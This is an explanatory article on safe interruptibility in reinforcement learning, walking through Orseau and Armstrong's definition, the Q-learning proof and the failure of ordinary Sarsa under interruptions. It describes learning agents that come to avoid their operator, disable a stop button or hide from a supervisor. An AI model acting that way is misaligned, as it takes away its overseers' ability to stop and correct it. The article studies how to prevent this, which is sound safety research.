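# Safe interruptibility proofs and what happens when the interruptions are not fixed

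## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safely interruptible?

A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, is safely interruptible if an operator can repeatedly override it while it learns without changing what it eventually learns to do. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong formally defined this property in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) and proved that some well-known learning algorithms have it. They were worried about a robot whose supervisor sometimes has to press a "big red button" to stop a harmful series of actions. If the robot expects reward from those actions, it may learn to avoid the presses, for example by disabling the button.

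The idea is close to corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that accept correction from their makers. Armstrong's *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016) defines corrigibility as safe change of an agent's values and interruptibility as safe change of its policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, presented the work as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Some later writers use "interruptibility" much more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The 2016 property assumes a working override and concerns only how using it affects learning.

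### Rewards, values and two learning rules

At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected value of the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

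Most of the theory relies on the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. An environment that satisfies this assumption is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The assumption restricts what can count as a state. For example, if the robot's battery level affects what happens next, the state s must include it.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q∗, satisfy an equation that links each state to its successors:

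Q∗(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over b of Q∗(s′, b) ]

An agent that had the table Q∗ could act optimally without further planning by taking the highest-valued action in every state. A learning agent starts with a table of guesses and corrects one entry after each step. While learning, it usually acts "ε-greedily", meaning that it takes the action with the highest value in its table with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε, so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates low.

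Q-learning and Sarsa are two rules for making the correction. Both move the old entry a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards a new estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

They differ in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action that the agent does take next. (The name spells out the data in the update: state, action, reward, state, action.)

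Suppose the current entry and the reward are both 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. In the next state, a good action is worth 1 and a poor one is worth 0.2. If the agent takes the poor action, Q-learning still raises the entry to 0.45, while Sarsa raises it only to 0.09. Both rules would raise it to 0.45 if the agent took the good action.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes off-policy algorithms, which may update their values using hypothetical actions, from on-policy algorithms, which learn strictly from the experience of executing some policy. In a standard teaching example, an agent has to cross a grid that runs along a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning, which is off-policy, learns the values of the shortest path, right along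 the edge, so a random move occasionally sends the agent over. Sarsa, which is on-policy, takes the random moves into account and settles on a longer path further from the drop. Sarsa's update does not distinguish a random move from an action that somebody else forced on the agent. In both cases, a′, the next action used in the update, is one that the agent's own ranking would not have picked.

### The warehouse robot

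Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers set the reward for carrying at 1 and the reward for sorting at 0.6. Going outside earns nothing by itself. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a human has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, which also earns the robot nothing.

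Counting the shutdowns, an attempt to fetch a box yields an average reward of 0.5 instead of 1, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes for 0.6. The designers still prefer carried boxes to sorted ones, and the human only meant to keep the robot out of the rain, but the robot treats the human's interruptions as part of the task.

If half of the robot's trips will fail, staying indoors does collect more reward, and Orseau and Armstrong accept this. They define an "int-optimal" policy, the base policy that earns the most given that the interruptions will continue, and note that it seems desirable for an agent to converge to it. They reject it as the goal because it also leads an agent to evade its supervisor. Staying indoors is harmless, but the same reasoning can lead a robot to break the button. They instead want an agent that treats interruptions as external to the task and, even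 after many of them, acts as if none would ever come again.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward after each interruption to cancel the bias. The method in the 2016 paper changes the agent's behaviour directly and leaves rewards and observations unchanged.

### The interruption scheme

In this framework, an interruption is a step on which an imposed policy chooses the agent's action. In the record, it then looks as if the agent had decided by itself to act differently for a while. The interruption scheme consists of three things that specify when and how interruptions happen.

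The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the current situation warrants an interruption. It might be 1 when a sensor detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion. The interruption cap, θₜ, limits the probability of an interruption at step t. At each step, a new random draw decides whether to interrupt the agent, with probability θₜ · I.

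If π is the base policy, the agent's own, then the interrupted policy INT(π) is a mixture. In an MDP, where I and π_INT depend only on the current state, it reads:

INT(π)(a | s) = θₜ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

For example, a state at the cliff's edge might have I = 1 and θ = 0.9. The interruption policy is always to step back, and the base policy is to walk forward with probability 0.95 and step back with probability 0.05. The robot then steps back with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and walks forward with probability 0.095. In states where I = 0, the robot follows the base policy.

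The cap means that the button sometimes does nothing, which is odd for a safety mechanism. Orseau and Armstrong need it because an agent that the operator always overrides in some state can never try its own actions there, and so may never learn which is best. They let some interruptions fail, but require θₜ to rise to 1 so that the chance of failure goes to 0. They treat I and θ as part of the agent, not its environment.

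### The definition

Let π∗ be the optimal policy for the task without interruptions. Let hₜ be the history of actions and observations up to step t, as the interrupted policy INT(π) produced it. Write V(π | hₜ) for the expected discounted reward from following π from that point on with no further interruptions. A base policy π is then safely interruptible if, for any initiation function I and any interruption policy π_INT, there exists a sequence of caps θₜ with limit 1 such that, with probability 1,

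V(π∗ | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0

and this has to hold in every environment of the class under study.

If an operator interrupts an agent for t steps and then stops for good, the agent's expected reward from that point can be compared with that of an expert in the same position, with the same past, that already knows the environment. For a safely interruptible agent, the difference shrinks towards zero as t grows. The base policy π is a learner whose table of Q-values keeps changing as the interrupted experience comes in, and the definition constrains what it learns in the limit.

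Because the definition specifies the interruptions first and the cap second, a designer may choose the cap to fit the interruption scheme. There may be no theorem that covers a button that must work every time from the first day.

An agent that already knows π∗ trivially meets the definition, whatever the caps, because it has no learning left for interruptions to distort. The int-optimal policy does not meet it in general.

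Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies from the same history, a method they took from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The method is meant for environments in which some mistakes are permanent. A learner that has burnt down the warehouse can never again earn what a perfect agent would have earned from the start, so the fair comparison is with a perfect agent that starts after the fire. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that an agent that enters a terrible state it cannot escape counts as optimal from then on, since no agent could do better there.

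The condition above is strong asymptotic optimality: the gap itself goes to zero. In the weak version only its average over time has to:

(1/t) · Σ [ V(π∗ | hₖ) − V(π | hₖ) ] → 0, summing over k = 1, …, t

Suppose an agent blunders at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and acts perfectly at all the others. By step 10,000 it has blundered on 1% of its steps, and by step 1,000,000 on 0.1%. It passes the weak version because this share shrinks toward zero, but it fails the strong version because the blunders never stop.

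The weak version exists because no agent can achieve the strong one in large classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent is strongly optimal across all deterministic computable environments (those that a computer program could generate), at least when the discounting is also computable. An agent in these environments has to keep exploring forever, in case an untried sequence of actions leads to a better reward. A weakly optimal agent does exist for geometric discounting, but no computer could run it.

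Orseau and Armstrong have a strong theorem for Q-learning in finite MDPs and a weak one for a variant of Lattimore and Hutter's idealised agent. The weak theorem caps the probability that a called-for interruption takes effect at θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which rises slowly towards 1. With natural logarithms, about 7% of called-for interruptions would still fail at the millionth step. To get this cap, they made the agent explore more often than the original. At the original rate of exploration, the cap would have had to follow 1 − 1/log(log t), and 38% would fail at the same step.

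### What the definition leaves open

Everything above describes the agent's behavior in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong write that any bias from interruptions "vanishes with time", but the definition sets no bound on how long that takes, so an agent could avoid its operator for its first million steps and still meet it.

The definition covers what happens when the agent regains control, because it values the base policy from whatever state the override leaves. In the limit, it therefore excludes an agent that goes wrong every time the operator returns control. Systems in use are far from the limit, and some have a weakness that a table of Q-values lacks. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose policy keeps a running memory of past observations, using the same kind of interruption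 scheme with the cap set to 1. During an override, the memory keeps updating on observations from a flight path the policy did not choose. Overrides made the memory less informative about the task and raised the risk of collision after the policy regained control. Redesigned memories reduced these collisions, the best of them by 74% compared with the ordinary recurrent policy. The study interrupted trained policies in simulation, so it does not test the 2016 theorems, but it shows that a flight can still go badly after an override ends safely.

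The definition also doesn't require obedience. The override works because the formula swaps one policy for another, whatever the agent has learned. A safely interruptible agent also has no reason to protect the button. Suppose that the receiver for the stop signal sits on the shortest route to the boxes, and that the robot can knock it off without losing any reward. The best policy for a world without interruptions may well go straight through it. Safe interruptibility usefully removes the agent's motive to attack the button to avoid being stopped, but engineers still have to protect the equipment. The Singapore document addresses this part of the problem by advising developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

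Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. This assumption matters because a safely interruptible agent is designed to learn nothing from interruptions about what its operator wants. If the reward function favours scraping along the walls, the robot will converge to the best wall-scraping policy just as it would have without interruptions, so the operator will have to keep stopping it for ever. Her interruptions can prevent damage, but somebody still has to correct the reward function.

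An agent should anticipate some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators switch off for an hour every night at 2am. Ideally, the robot would finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so. They leave this case open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution.

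## How does the proof for Q-learning work?

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under a suitable cap, an agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, even if an operator calls for an interruption at every step. Q-learning then finds the optimal values Q∗, by a convergence result from the early 1990s that holds however the actions are chosen.

### The assumptions

Orseau and Armstrong assume an MDP with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. They call such an environment "communicating". Whatever the agent does in it, it can get back to where it was and try something else.

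Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, show that Q-learning needs this condition. Their counterexample has one action per state, a reward of 1 at every step and a discount of 0, so every entry of Q∗ is 1. If the agent cannot reach some state from where it starts, that state's entry keeps its initial value, whatever the learning rates.

Rewards must also stay within fixed limits. If no reward is larger than R, no Q-value can be larger than R/(1 − γ), which is ten times R at γ = 0.9.

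The last assumption concerns the learning rate α. Write α₁, α₂, α₃, … for the rates that the agent uses at successive updates of one entry. For every state and action, they have to satisfy

Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞

The condition on the plain sum lets the agent move an entry as far as it needs to. With rates of 1/(k + 1)², which have a finite sum, the initial guess would still make up half of the entry even after infinitely many updates. The condition on the squares makes the noise die out. With a constant rate of 0.1, an entry would keep moving up and down with the most recent rewards. Rates of 1/(k + 1) meet both conditions and make the entry a plain average of the initial guess and all the estimates so far.

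Tsitsiklis (1994) notes in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* that the condition on the rates already requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the agent updates an entry only ten times, it uses only ten rates, and ten fractions cannot sum to infinity. A designer therefore cannot meet the condition just by picking a good formula for α.

### Who may choose the actions

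Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first detailed proof that Q-learning converges. Their theorem places only one condition on the agent's experience, that it include infinitely many tries of each action in each state. They grant that this may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. The steps do not have to be consecutive. If someone moves a robot to another room between steps, the theorem still applies, as long as the robot does not record the move as an effect of its last action.

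Tsitsiklis pointed out that their proof implicitly treats the learning rates as fixed in advance, including which entry the agent updates at each step. An ordinary ε-greedy agent already violates this assumption, because its choices depend on random draws and on its own Q-table. An operator who sometimes interrupts the agent makes the sequence of updates even less predictable.

Tsitsiklis removed the restriction by letting the choice of what to update depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on random outcomes that the environment has yet to produce. The theorem therefore does not cover an operator who lets a risky action go ahead only when it is about to succeed, which would make the action look better than it is. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh obtained a similar result at about the same time in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (1993),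 and Orseau and Armstrong build on the journal version of that paper.

There is little reason to doubt the classical theorem that Q-learning converges with probability 1. Zhang (2025) verified it in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* using Lean 4, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof.

### The int-GLIE condition

Safe interruptibility is a property of a policy, so the table must converge and the base policy must also eventually act on the table's values. An agent that always explores at a fixed rate never fully does this. Singh and colleagues call learning policies that avoid this problem "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Under such a policy, the chance of a non-greedy action goes to zero, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. An ε-greedy agent is GLIE if ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current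 state so far and c lies between 0 and 1.

An interrupted policy is not GLIE in general. Where I(s) = 1, the rising cap pushes it towards the interruption policy, which may have nothing to do with the highest-valued action. Orseau and Armstrong therefore split the condition between the two policies. An interrupted policy is "int-GLIE" if

(a) the base policy becomes greedy in the limit, and

(b) the interrupted policy takes each action in each state infinitely often.

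Part (b) has to be about the interrupted policy because the agent learns only from actions it executes.

The difficulty is that ε has to fall to 0 while the cap θ rises to 1, and both changes leave the agent fewer chances to explore.

### How fast the cap may rise

Consider an action that the base policy ranks low and the interruption policy never takes. To execute it, the agent has to escape the interruption, then explore, and then happen to pick this action out of the m available. The probability of any action therefore satisfies

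P(a | s) ≥ (1 − θ) · ε · 1/m

This holds for every initiation function, because I(s) is never more than 1. It also holds for every interruption policy, because it leaves out any tries that the interruptions might add.

Orseau and Armstrong's Proposition 11 gives two schedules for ε and θ that make the interrupted policy int-GLIE. One of them counts the visits n to the current state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

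where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. The two square roots multiply to n, so each action has a probability of at least cc′/(mn) at the n-th visit. Without interruptions, exploration alone could have fallen as fast as 1/n. The schedule divides that allowance equally between exploration and the cap.

Take two actions, c = c′ = 1, and an operator who calls for an interruption at every visit. Each action then has a probability of at least 1/(2n) at the n-th visit, and the guaranteed expected number of tries after N visits is

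½ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

This comes to about 4.9 after 10,000 visits and 7.2 after a million. It grows without limit, but very slowly. With the same exploration and no interruptions, the figures would be about 99 and 999.

An infinite expected number of tries does not guarantee that the agent will make infinitely many. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of independent events sum to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen. The tries here are not independent, because the result of each one changes the table and so the later choices. Singh and colleagues had the same problem and used an extended version of the lemma, which conditions each probability on everything that came before. The bound of 1/(2n) holds whatever came before, so the extended lemma applies. If the action has exactly this minimum probability, the chance that the agent has never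 tried it is about 0.6% after 10,000 visits and 0.06% after a million.

So far, the argument only covers states that the agent visits infinitely often. To show that this includes every state, suppose that the agent visited some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Because the environment is communicating, some action in a state from the first group has a positive probability of leading to a state in the second. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it also reaches the state in the second group infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

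If the cap changes to 1 − 1/n and exploration stays the same, the minimum probability becomes 1/(2n√n). Over infinitely many visits, these probabilities sum to only about 1.3, so the guarantee is lost. In the worst case, the agent tries an action only finitely many times, because if the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. If its table starts by ranking the best action too low and no later experience lowers the alternative, the agent has about a 22% chance of never trying the best action.

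The following figures are expected values for two actions and ε = 1/√n, when the operator calls for an interruption at every visit. A "failed" interruption is one the operator calls for but the cap blocks.

| Cap at the n-th visit | Failed interruptions in 10,000 visits | Guaranteed tries in 10,000 visits | Guaranteed tries in a million visits | Guaranteed tries in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
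| 1 − 1/√n | 199 | 4.9 | 7.2 | infinite |
| 1 − 0.01/√n | 2 | 0.049 | 0.072 | infinite |
| 1 − 1/n | 9.8 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

With c′ = 1, the cap is 0 at the first visit to a state and 0.29 at the second, so the button is least effective when the agent has learned the least. A designer can avoid this by choosing c′ = 0.01, which lets the button work 99% of the time from the start. Proposition 11 still holds, but the guaranteed number of tries doesn't reach 1 until after more than 10⁸⁶ visits. Over any observable period, the cap of 1 − 1/n allows more exploration than this one, even though it lacks the guarantee.

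Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the cap could rise faster without losing every convergence guarantee. This sum would allow it if exploration faded more slowly, since only the product of ε and 1 − θ matters. For example, ε = 1/n^0.1 and θ = 1 − 1/n^0.9 give the same 1/(2n) as before. At the 10,000th visit, the cap is then 0.99975 instead of 0.99, but the base policy still explores 40% of the time. But if the total number of failed interruptions were finite, after the last failure the agent would never again try an action that the interruption policy avoids. In the worst case, the button therefore has to keep failing forever, although more and more rarely.

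These schedules allow for an operator who wants to interrupt at every visit to a state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) adapts them to several learners and suggests that a faster schedule may be enough in practice because real operators interrupt less. That seems right for states where the operator rarely steps in, but the cap hardly matters in those states anyway.

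The other schedule in Proposition 11 depends on the time step t and not on visit counts:

ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t

The agent no longer has to count its visits to each state. But its exploration now fades even while it is somewhere else, so the proof has to show that it gets back to each state often enough. Let M be the "diameter" of the environment, meaning that between any two states there is a policy that makes the trip in M steps or fewer on average. By Markov's inequality, such a policy arrives within 2M steps at least half the time. The agent might follow it by pure luck, if it escapes interruption and explores in the right direction 2M times in a row, and might then take the action in question. Apart from a constant factor, the probability of all this is at least

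1/(log t)^(4M + 2)

This power of log t eventually grows more slowly than t, however large M is. The probabilities therefore sum to infinity, and the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma again gives infinitely many tries.

The bound is useless as an estimate of how much an agent will explore. With M = 5, it guarantees less than one expected try in the first 10⁴⁴ steps. A real agent would usually explore far more, since its greedy actions also move it around the environment, but the proof doesn't rely on those actions.

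### Why the table converges

Given infinite exploration, the classical theorem does the rest. It relies on the Bellman operator H, which turns one table of values q into another:

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · expected value of [ max over b of q(s′, b) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, and Q∗ is the fixed point of H, the one table that H leaves unchanged.

The operator printed in Orseau and Armstrong's paper lacks the factor γ. This must be a slip, since their update rule includes it, as does the same operator in Nanda and Chen. Without γ, the proof would fail. In an environment with one state, one action and a reward of 1, the fixed-point equation would be q = 1 + q, which has no solution. With γ = 0.9, the equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, so q = 10.

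The discount also makes H a "contraction", an operation that brings any two tables closer together. Suppose that no entry of q differs from the same entry of q′ by more than D. Then the highest values in any state also differ by at most D. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and γ shrinks it:

max |Hq − Hq′| ≤ γ · max |q − q′|

If q′ is Q∗, the left side is the largest error in the table after one application of H. Each application multiplies this error by at most γ, so 44 applications remove at least 99% of it when γ = 0.9.

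The agent can't apply H directly because it doesn't know the probabilities of the next states. Jaakkola and colleagues describe Q-learning as a way to apply it by sampling. The agent takes one step, sees the reward and the next state, and computes r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b). A single result may be far off, but the results average to (HQ)(s, a).

To prove convergence, write Δₜ = Qₜ − Q∗ for the error at step t. Subtracting Q∗(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

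Δₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − αₜ) · Δₜ(s, a) + αₜ · Fₜ(s, a)

with Fₜ(s, a) = r + γ · max over b of Qₜ(s′, b) − Q∗(s, a)

Orseau and Armstrong then use a stochastic convergence lemma from Jaakkola and colleagues, in the slightly extended form that Singh and colleagues gave it. A process of this form goes to zero with probability 1 if it meets four conditions:

1. The table has finitely many entries.
2. The learning rates lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the two conditions on their sums.
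3. Given the past, the expected value of Fₜ is at most γ · max |Δₜ| + cₜ in size, where cₜ goes to zero.
4. Given the past, the variance of Fₜ is at most C · (1 + max |Δₜ|)² for some constant C.

The third condition is the same contraction property, because the expected value of Fₜ is (HQₜ)(s, a) − Q∗(s, a). For Q-learning, the extra term cₜ is zero. Singh and colleagues added it to handle Sarsa, whose updates include exploratory actions. Under interruptions, Sarsa converges to a different fixed point. The fourth condition follows from the limits on the rewards.

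Tsitsiklis's proof of convergence shows roughly why conditions like these are sufficient. Suppose that, from some time on, no entry of the table is wrong by more than D. Each new estimate is then wrong by at most γD on average, plus noise. The learning rates average the noise away, so after enough updates an entry is wrong by little more than γD. Once this is true of every entry, the same argument applies to the smaller bound, and repeating it shrinks the bound to zero.

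Some entries may take much longer to converge than others. An operator who keeps the robot indoors nine days out of ten slows the learning of outdoor values, which delays each round of the argument. Those values still converge to Q∗, however long the delay, as long as the updates never stop. Tsitsiklis deliberately avoided a more common method of proof, which would have required every state-action pair to occur with a well-defined average frequency. He thought this assumption unnatural for Q-learning, and it would be even more awkward for an agent whose operator keeps changing where it goes.

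### The theorem

Under the assumptions above, the base policy of Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the interrupted Q-learning policy is int-GLIE and θ goes to 1 in every state (Theorem 14).

By part (b) of int-GLIE, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so its table converges to Q∗. Eventually, the error in every entry stays below half the smallest gap in value between a best action and the next best one. From then on, the highest-valued action in the table is a best action in every state. By part (a), the base policy takes that action with probability approaching 1. Its expected reward without further interruptions therefore approaches that of the optimal policy π∗ from the same history, as the definition requires.

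The result is slightly stronger than the definition, which only requires some cap to exist for each pair of initiation function and interruption policy. The schedules of Proposition 11 work for every such pair, so the designer does not have to know in which states the operator will step in, or what she will make the robot do there. Neither the definition nor the theorem gives a rate of convergence.

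Interruptions enter the proof only through exploration. They change how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value that the updates aim at, because of a simple property of the Q-learning target, r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b). Given the state and the executed action, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment:

P(r, s′ | s, a, interrupted) = P(r, s′ | s, a, not interrupted)

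The maximum over b doesn't depend on which action comes next, forced or not. El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this property into a general condition. They call a learning rule "neutral" if its update does not depend on θ and, given the state, the action and the current table, neither does the experience it uses.

The action in the formula has to be the one the robot executes. Suppose the robot proposes to walk forward, the operator makes it step back, and the robot updates its entry for walking forward. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, nine out of ten updates to that entry would use the result of stepping back, and the share would grow as θ rose. The entry would then depend on the operator's interruptions, and the proof would fail.

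Watkins and Dayan's older proof makes the role of the executed action easy to see. They imagine writing each step the agent takes on a card, with the state, action, next state, reward and learning rate, and stacking the cards in order. The bottom card holds the agent's initial guesses. The stack defines a game. To take an action in some state, a player searches down from the top for the first card with that state and action, and replays it with a probability equal to its learning rate. Otherwise she discards it and looks for the next match. After a replay, she continues from the next state on the card, using only the cards below it. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's table after n steps contains exactly the optimal values for this game with n cards, and that the game becomes more like the real environment as the stack grows. The cards do not record who chose the action, so a step the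 operator forced on the robot counts the same as one the robot chose.

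## Why does ordinary Sarsa fail, and what repairs it?

Sarsa's target uses the next action the agent executes, so interruptions alter it, while they leave the Q-learning target unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state environment to show that this change can affect what the agent decides to do.

### A two-state example

The agent starts in state s1 with a discount factor of 0.5. In s1, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to s2, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in s1. In s2, a gives 1 and b gives 0, and both lead back to s1, so the environment is communicating. The operator interrupts the agent only in s2, forcing it to take b.

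Without interruptions, the best policy is to choose a. Always choosing a earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, while always choosing b in s1 earns 0.9 at every step, for a return of 1.8.

Now let p be the probability that the operator's interruption takes effect in s2, so p = θ · I(s2). For an agent that always chooses a, the values of the two states satisfy

V(s1) = 1 + 0.5 · V(s2)

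V(s2) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 0 + 0.5 · V(s1)

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.75 · V(s1) = 1.5 − 0.5p, so

V(s1) = 2 − 2p/3

Choosing b is still worth 1.8, because an agent that stays in s1 is never interrupted. The two choices are equally good at p = 0.3. Above that, an agent that counts the interruptions does better by staying out of s2.

Orseau and Armstrong use a rougher calculation. They assume that θ is at least 0.5 and show that always choosing a is then worth less than 1.75. This bound comes from a reward of 1 now, an average of 0.5 at the next step and 1 at every step after that, which discounts to 1 + 0.25 + 0.5. It is too high because it ignores all interruptions after the first (the exact value at p = 0.5 is about 1.67), but they only need a value below 1.8.

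The int-optimal policy, the one that earns the most given that the interruptions continue, therefore chooses b in s1 once p is above 0.3. The definition compares policies without further interruptions, and there this policy is worth 1.8 and the optimal policy 2. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so its average over time is also 0.2, and the policy fails even the weak version of the definition (Theorem 8). Changing the schedule for the cap would not help, because every permitted schedule rises to 1 and so eventually passes 0.3.

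The trivial counterpart, Theorem 7, is that the optimal policy is itself safely interruptible under any interruption scheme. A designer could therefore train an agent to convergence without an interruption button and add one afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong mention this option, but they are interested in agents that keep learning while people use them.

As in the cliff example, an agent's own exploration can have the same effect as an operator. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and a discount of 0.9, in which the better of two actions is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, these values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action becomes the better one. This happens because the first action leads to a state where a random move can greatly reduce the agent's reward.

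### What interrupted Sarsa learns

Without an operator, Sarsa does converge to the optimal values Q∗, provided that its policy is GLIE. To prove this, Singh and colleagues write Sarsa's target as the Q-learning target plus a correction:

C = γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The correction is zero whenever the next action a′ is greedy. As exploration fades, the correction's expected value goes to zero and serves as the vanishing term cₜ in the stochastic convergence lemma. This step also requires the table to stay bounded. It does, because Sarsa's values lie between those of two Q-learning processes that update the same entries in the same order, one using the maximum over next actions and the other the minimum.

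With interruptions, the argument fails at the correction. In s2, the rising cap makes the probability of b approach 1. The optimal values there are 2 for a and 1 for b, so when the table holds the optimal values, the expected correction approaches 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5.

Suppose an agent has learned the optimal table. It takes a in s1, and the operator then forces it to take b in s2. The Q-learning target for the first action is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, this one interruption lowers Sarsa's entry for a in s1 from 2 to 1.75. The entry for b in s1 is 1.9, so the agent now prefers to stay in s1.

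Lemma 16 identifies the table that interrupted Sarsa moves towards. Leaving out exploration, its Bellman operator is

(H_INT q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · expected value of [ θ · I(s′) · (average of q(s′, b) over b drawn from π_INT) + (1 − θ · I(s′)) · max over b of q(s′, b) ]

This operator is a contraction for the same reason as the Q-learning operator. Averaging under π_INT, like taking a maximum, cannot increase the difference between two tables. Exploration adds an error that disappears as ε goes to 0.

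The fixed point of this operator gives the best values obtainable when the interruptions are part of the environment. An agent that acts greedily on these values therefore follows an int-optimal policy. Orseau and Armstrong can thus reuse the two-state example to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense (Theorem 15).

In the example, with p approaching 1, the tables are:

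| State and action | Optimal value Q∗ | Limit of interrupted Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| s1, a | 2 | 1.45 |
| s1, b | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| s2, a | 2 | 1.9 |
| s2, b | 1 | 0.9 |

Sarsa still ranks the actions in s2 correctly and would take a there if the operator left it alone. The ranking changes only in s1, where nobody ever interrupts it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes this pattern in general terms. A learner of this kind accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores overrides at the current step when it compares actions. It therefore has an incentive to steer towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has no incentive to choose a different action merely to avoid an override at the current step.

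Sarsa's fixed point, and so what the agent learns, depends on θ, I and π_INT. If I(s2) were 0.2, p would settle at 0.2 and Sarsa would still choose a, although its estimate of s1's value would be only about 1.87. If the interruption policy chose a in s2, there would be no bias. Sarsa still fails the definition because safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy.

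The fixed point also moves while the agent learns, because θ changes. Once p is above 0.3, the entry for a in s1 is 1.95 − 0.5p, which is 1.455 at p = 0.99 and 1.45 in the limit. The stochastic convergence lemma requires a fixed target, but the printed proof of Lemma 16 includes only the effect of exploration in the vanishing term cₜ. This gap is easy to close by taking the fixed point for θ = 1 as the target and adding to cₜ an error proportional to 1 − θₜ, which also goes to zero. I and π_INT don't move the fixed point, because the proof treats them as fixed functions of the state.

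Sarsa's values thus converge only because the interruption scheme converges. Langlois and Everitt's more general convergence theorem explicitly requires that the rule supplying the next action in the update converge and that a fixed point exist. Neither condition is guaranteed when the operator's habits keep changing or the operator reacts to the agent's policy.

### Safe Sarsa

To repair Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong change where the next action in the update comes from:

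Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, ã) ], with ã drawn from the base policy π(· | s′)

The action a on the left is still the action the agent executed in s. The action ã is one the base policy might have taken in s′, whichever action the agent executed there. Even if the operator forces b in s2, ã will usually still be a, and the target for choosing a in s1 stays at 2.

The fixed point is now

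Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · expected value of Q(s′, ã)

which contains neither θ, I nor π_INT. It is the fixed point that ordinary Sarsa would have if there were no operator. Theorem 17 states that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense if it is int-GLIE, the same condition as for Q-learning.

Most of the proof is already done. The correction C now uses ã instead of the executed action, so it goes to zero as the base policy becomes greedy, however often the operator interrupts. The table therefore converges to Q∗, and the last step is the same as for Q-learning.

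Safe Sarsa and Q-learning must both become greedy in the limit so that they eventually act on what they have learned. Safe Sarsa also needs this because its values depend on the base policy, so exploration that never fades distorts the values it learns.

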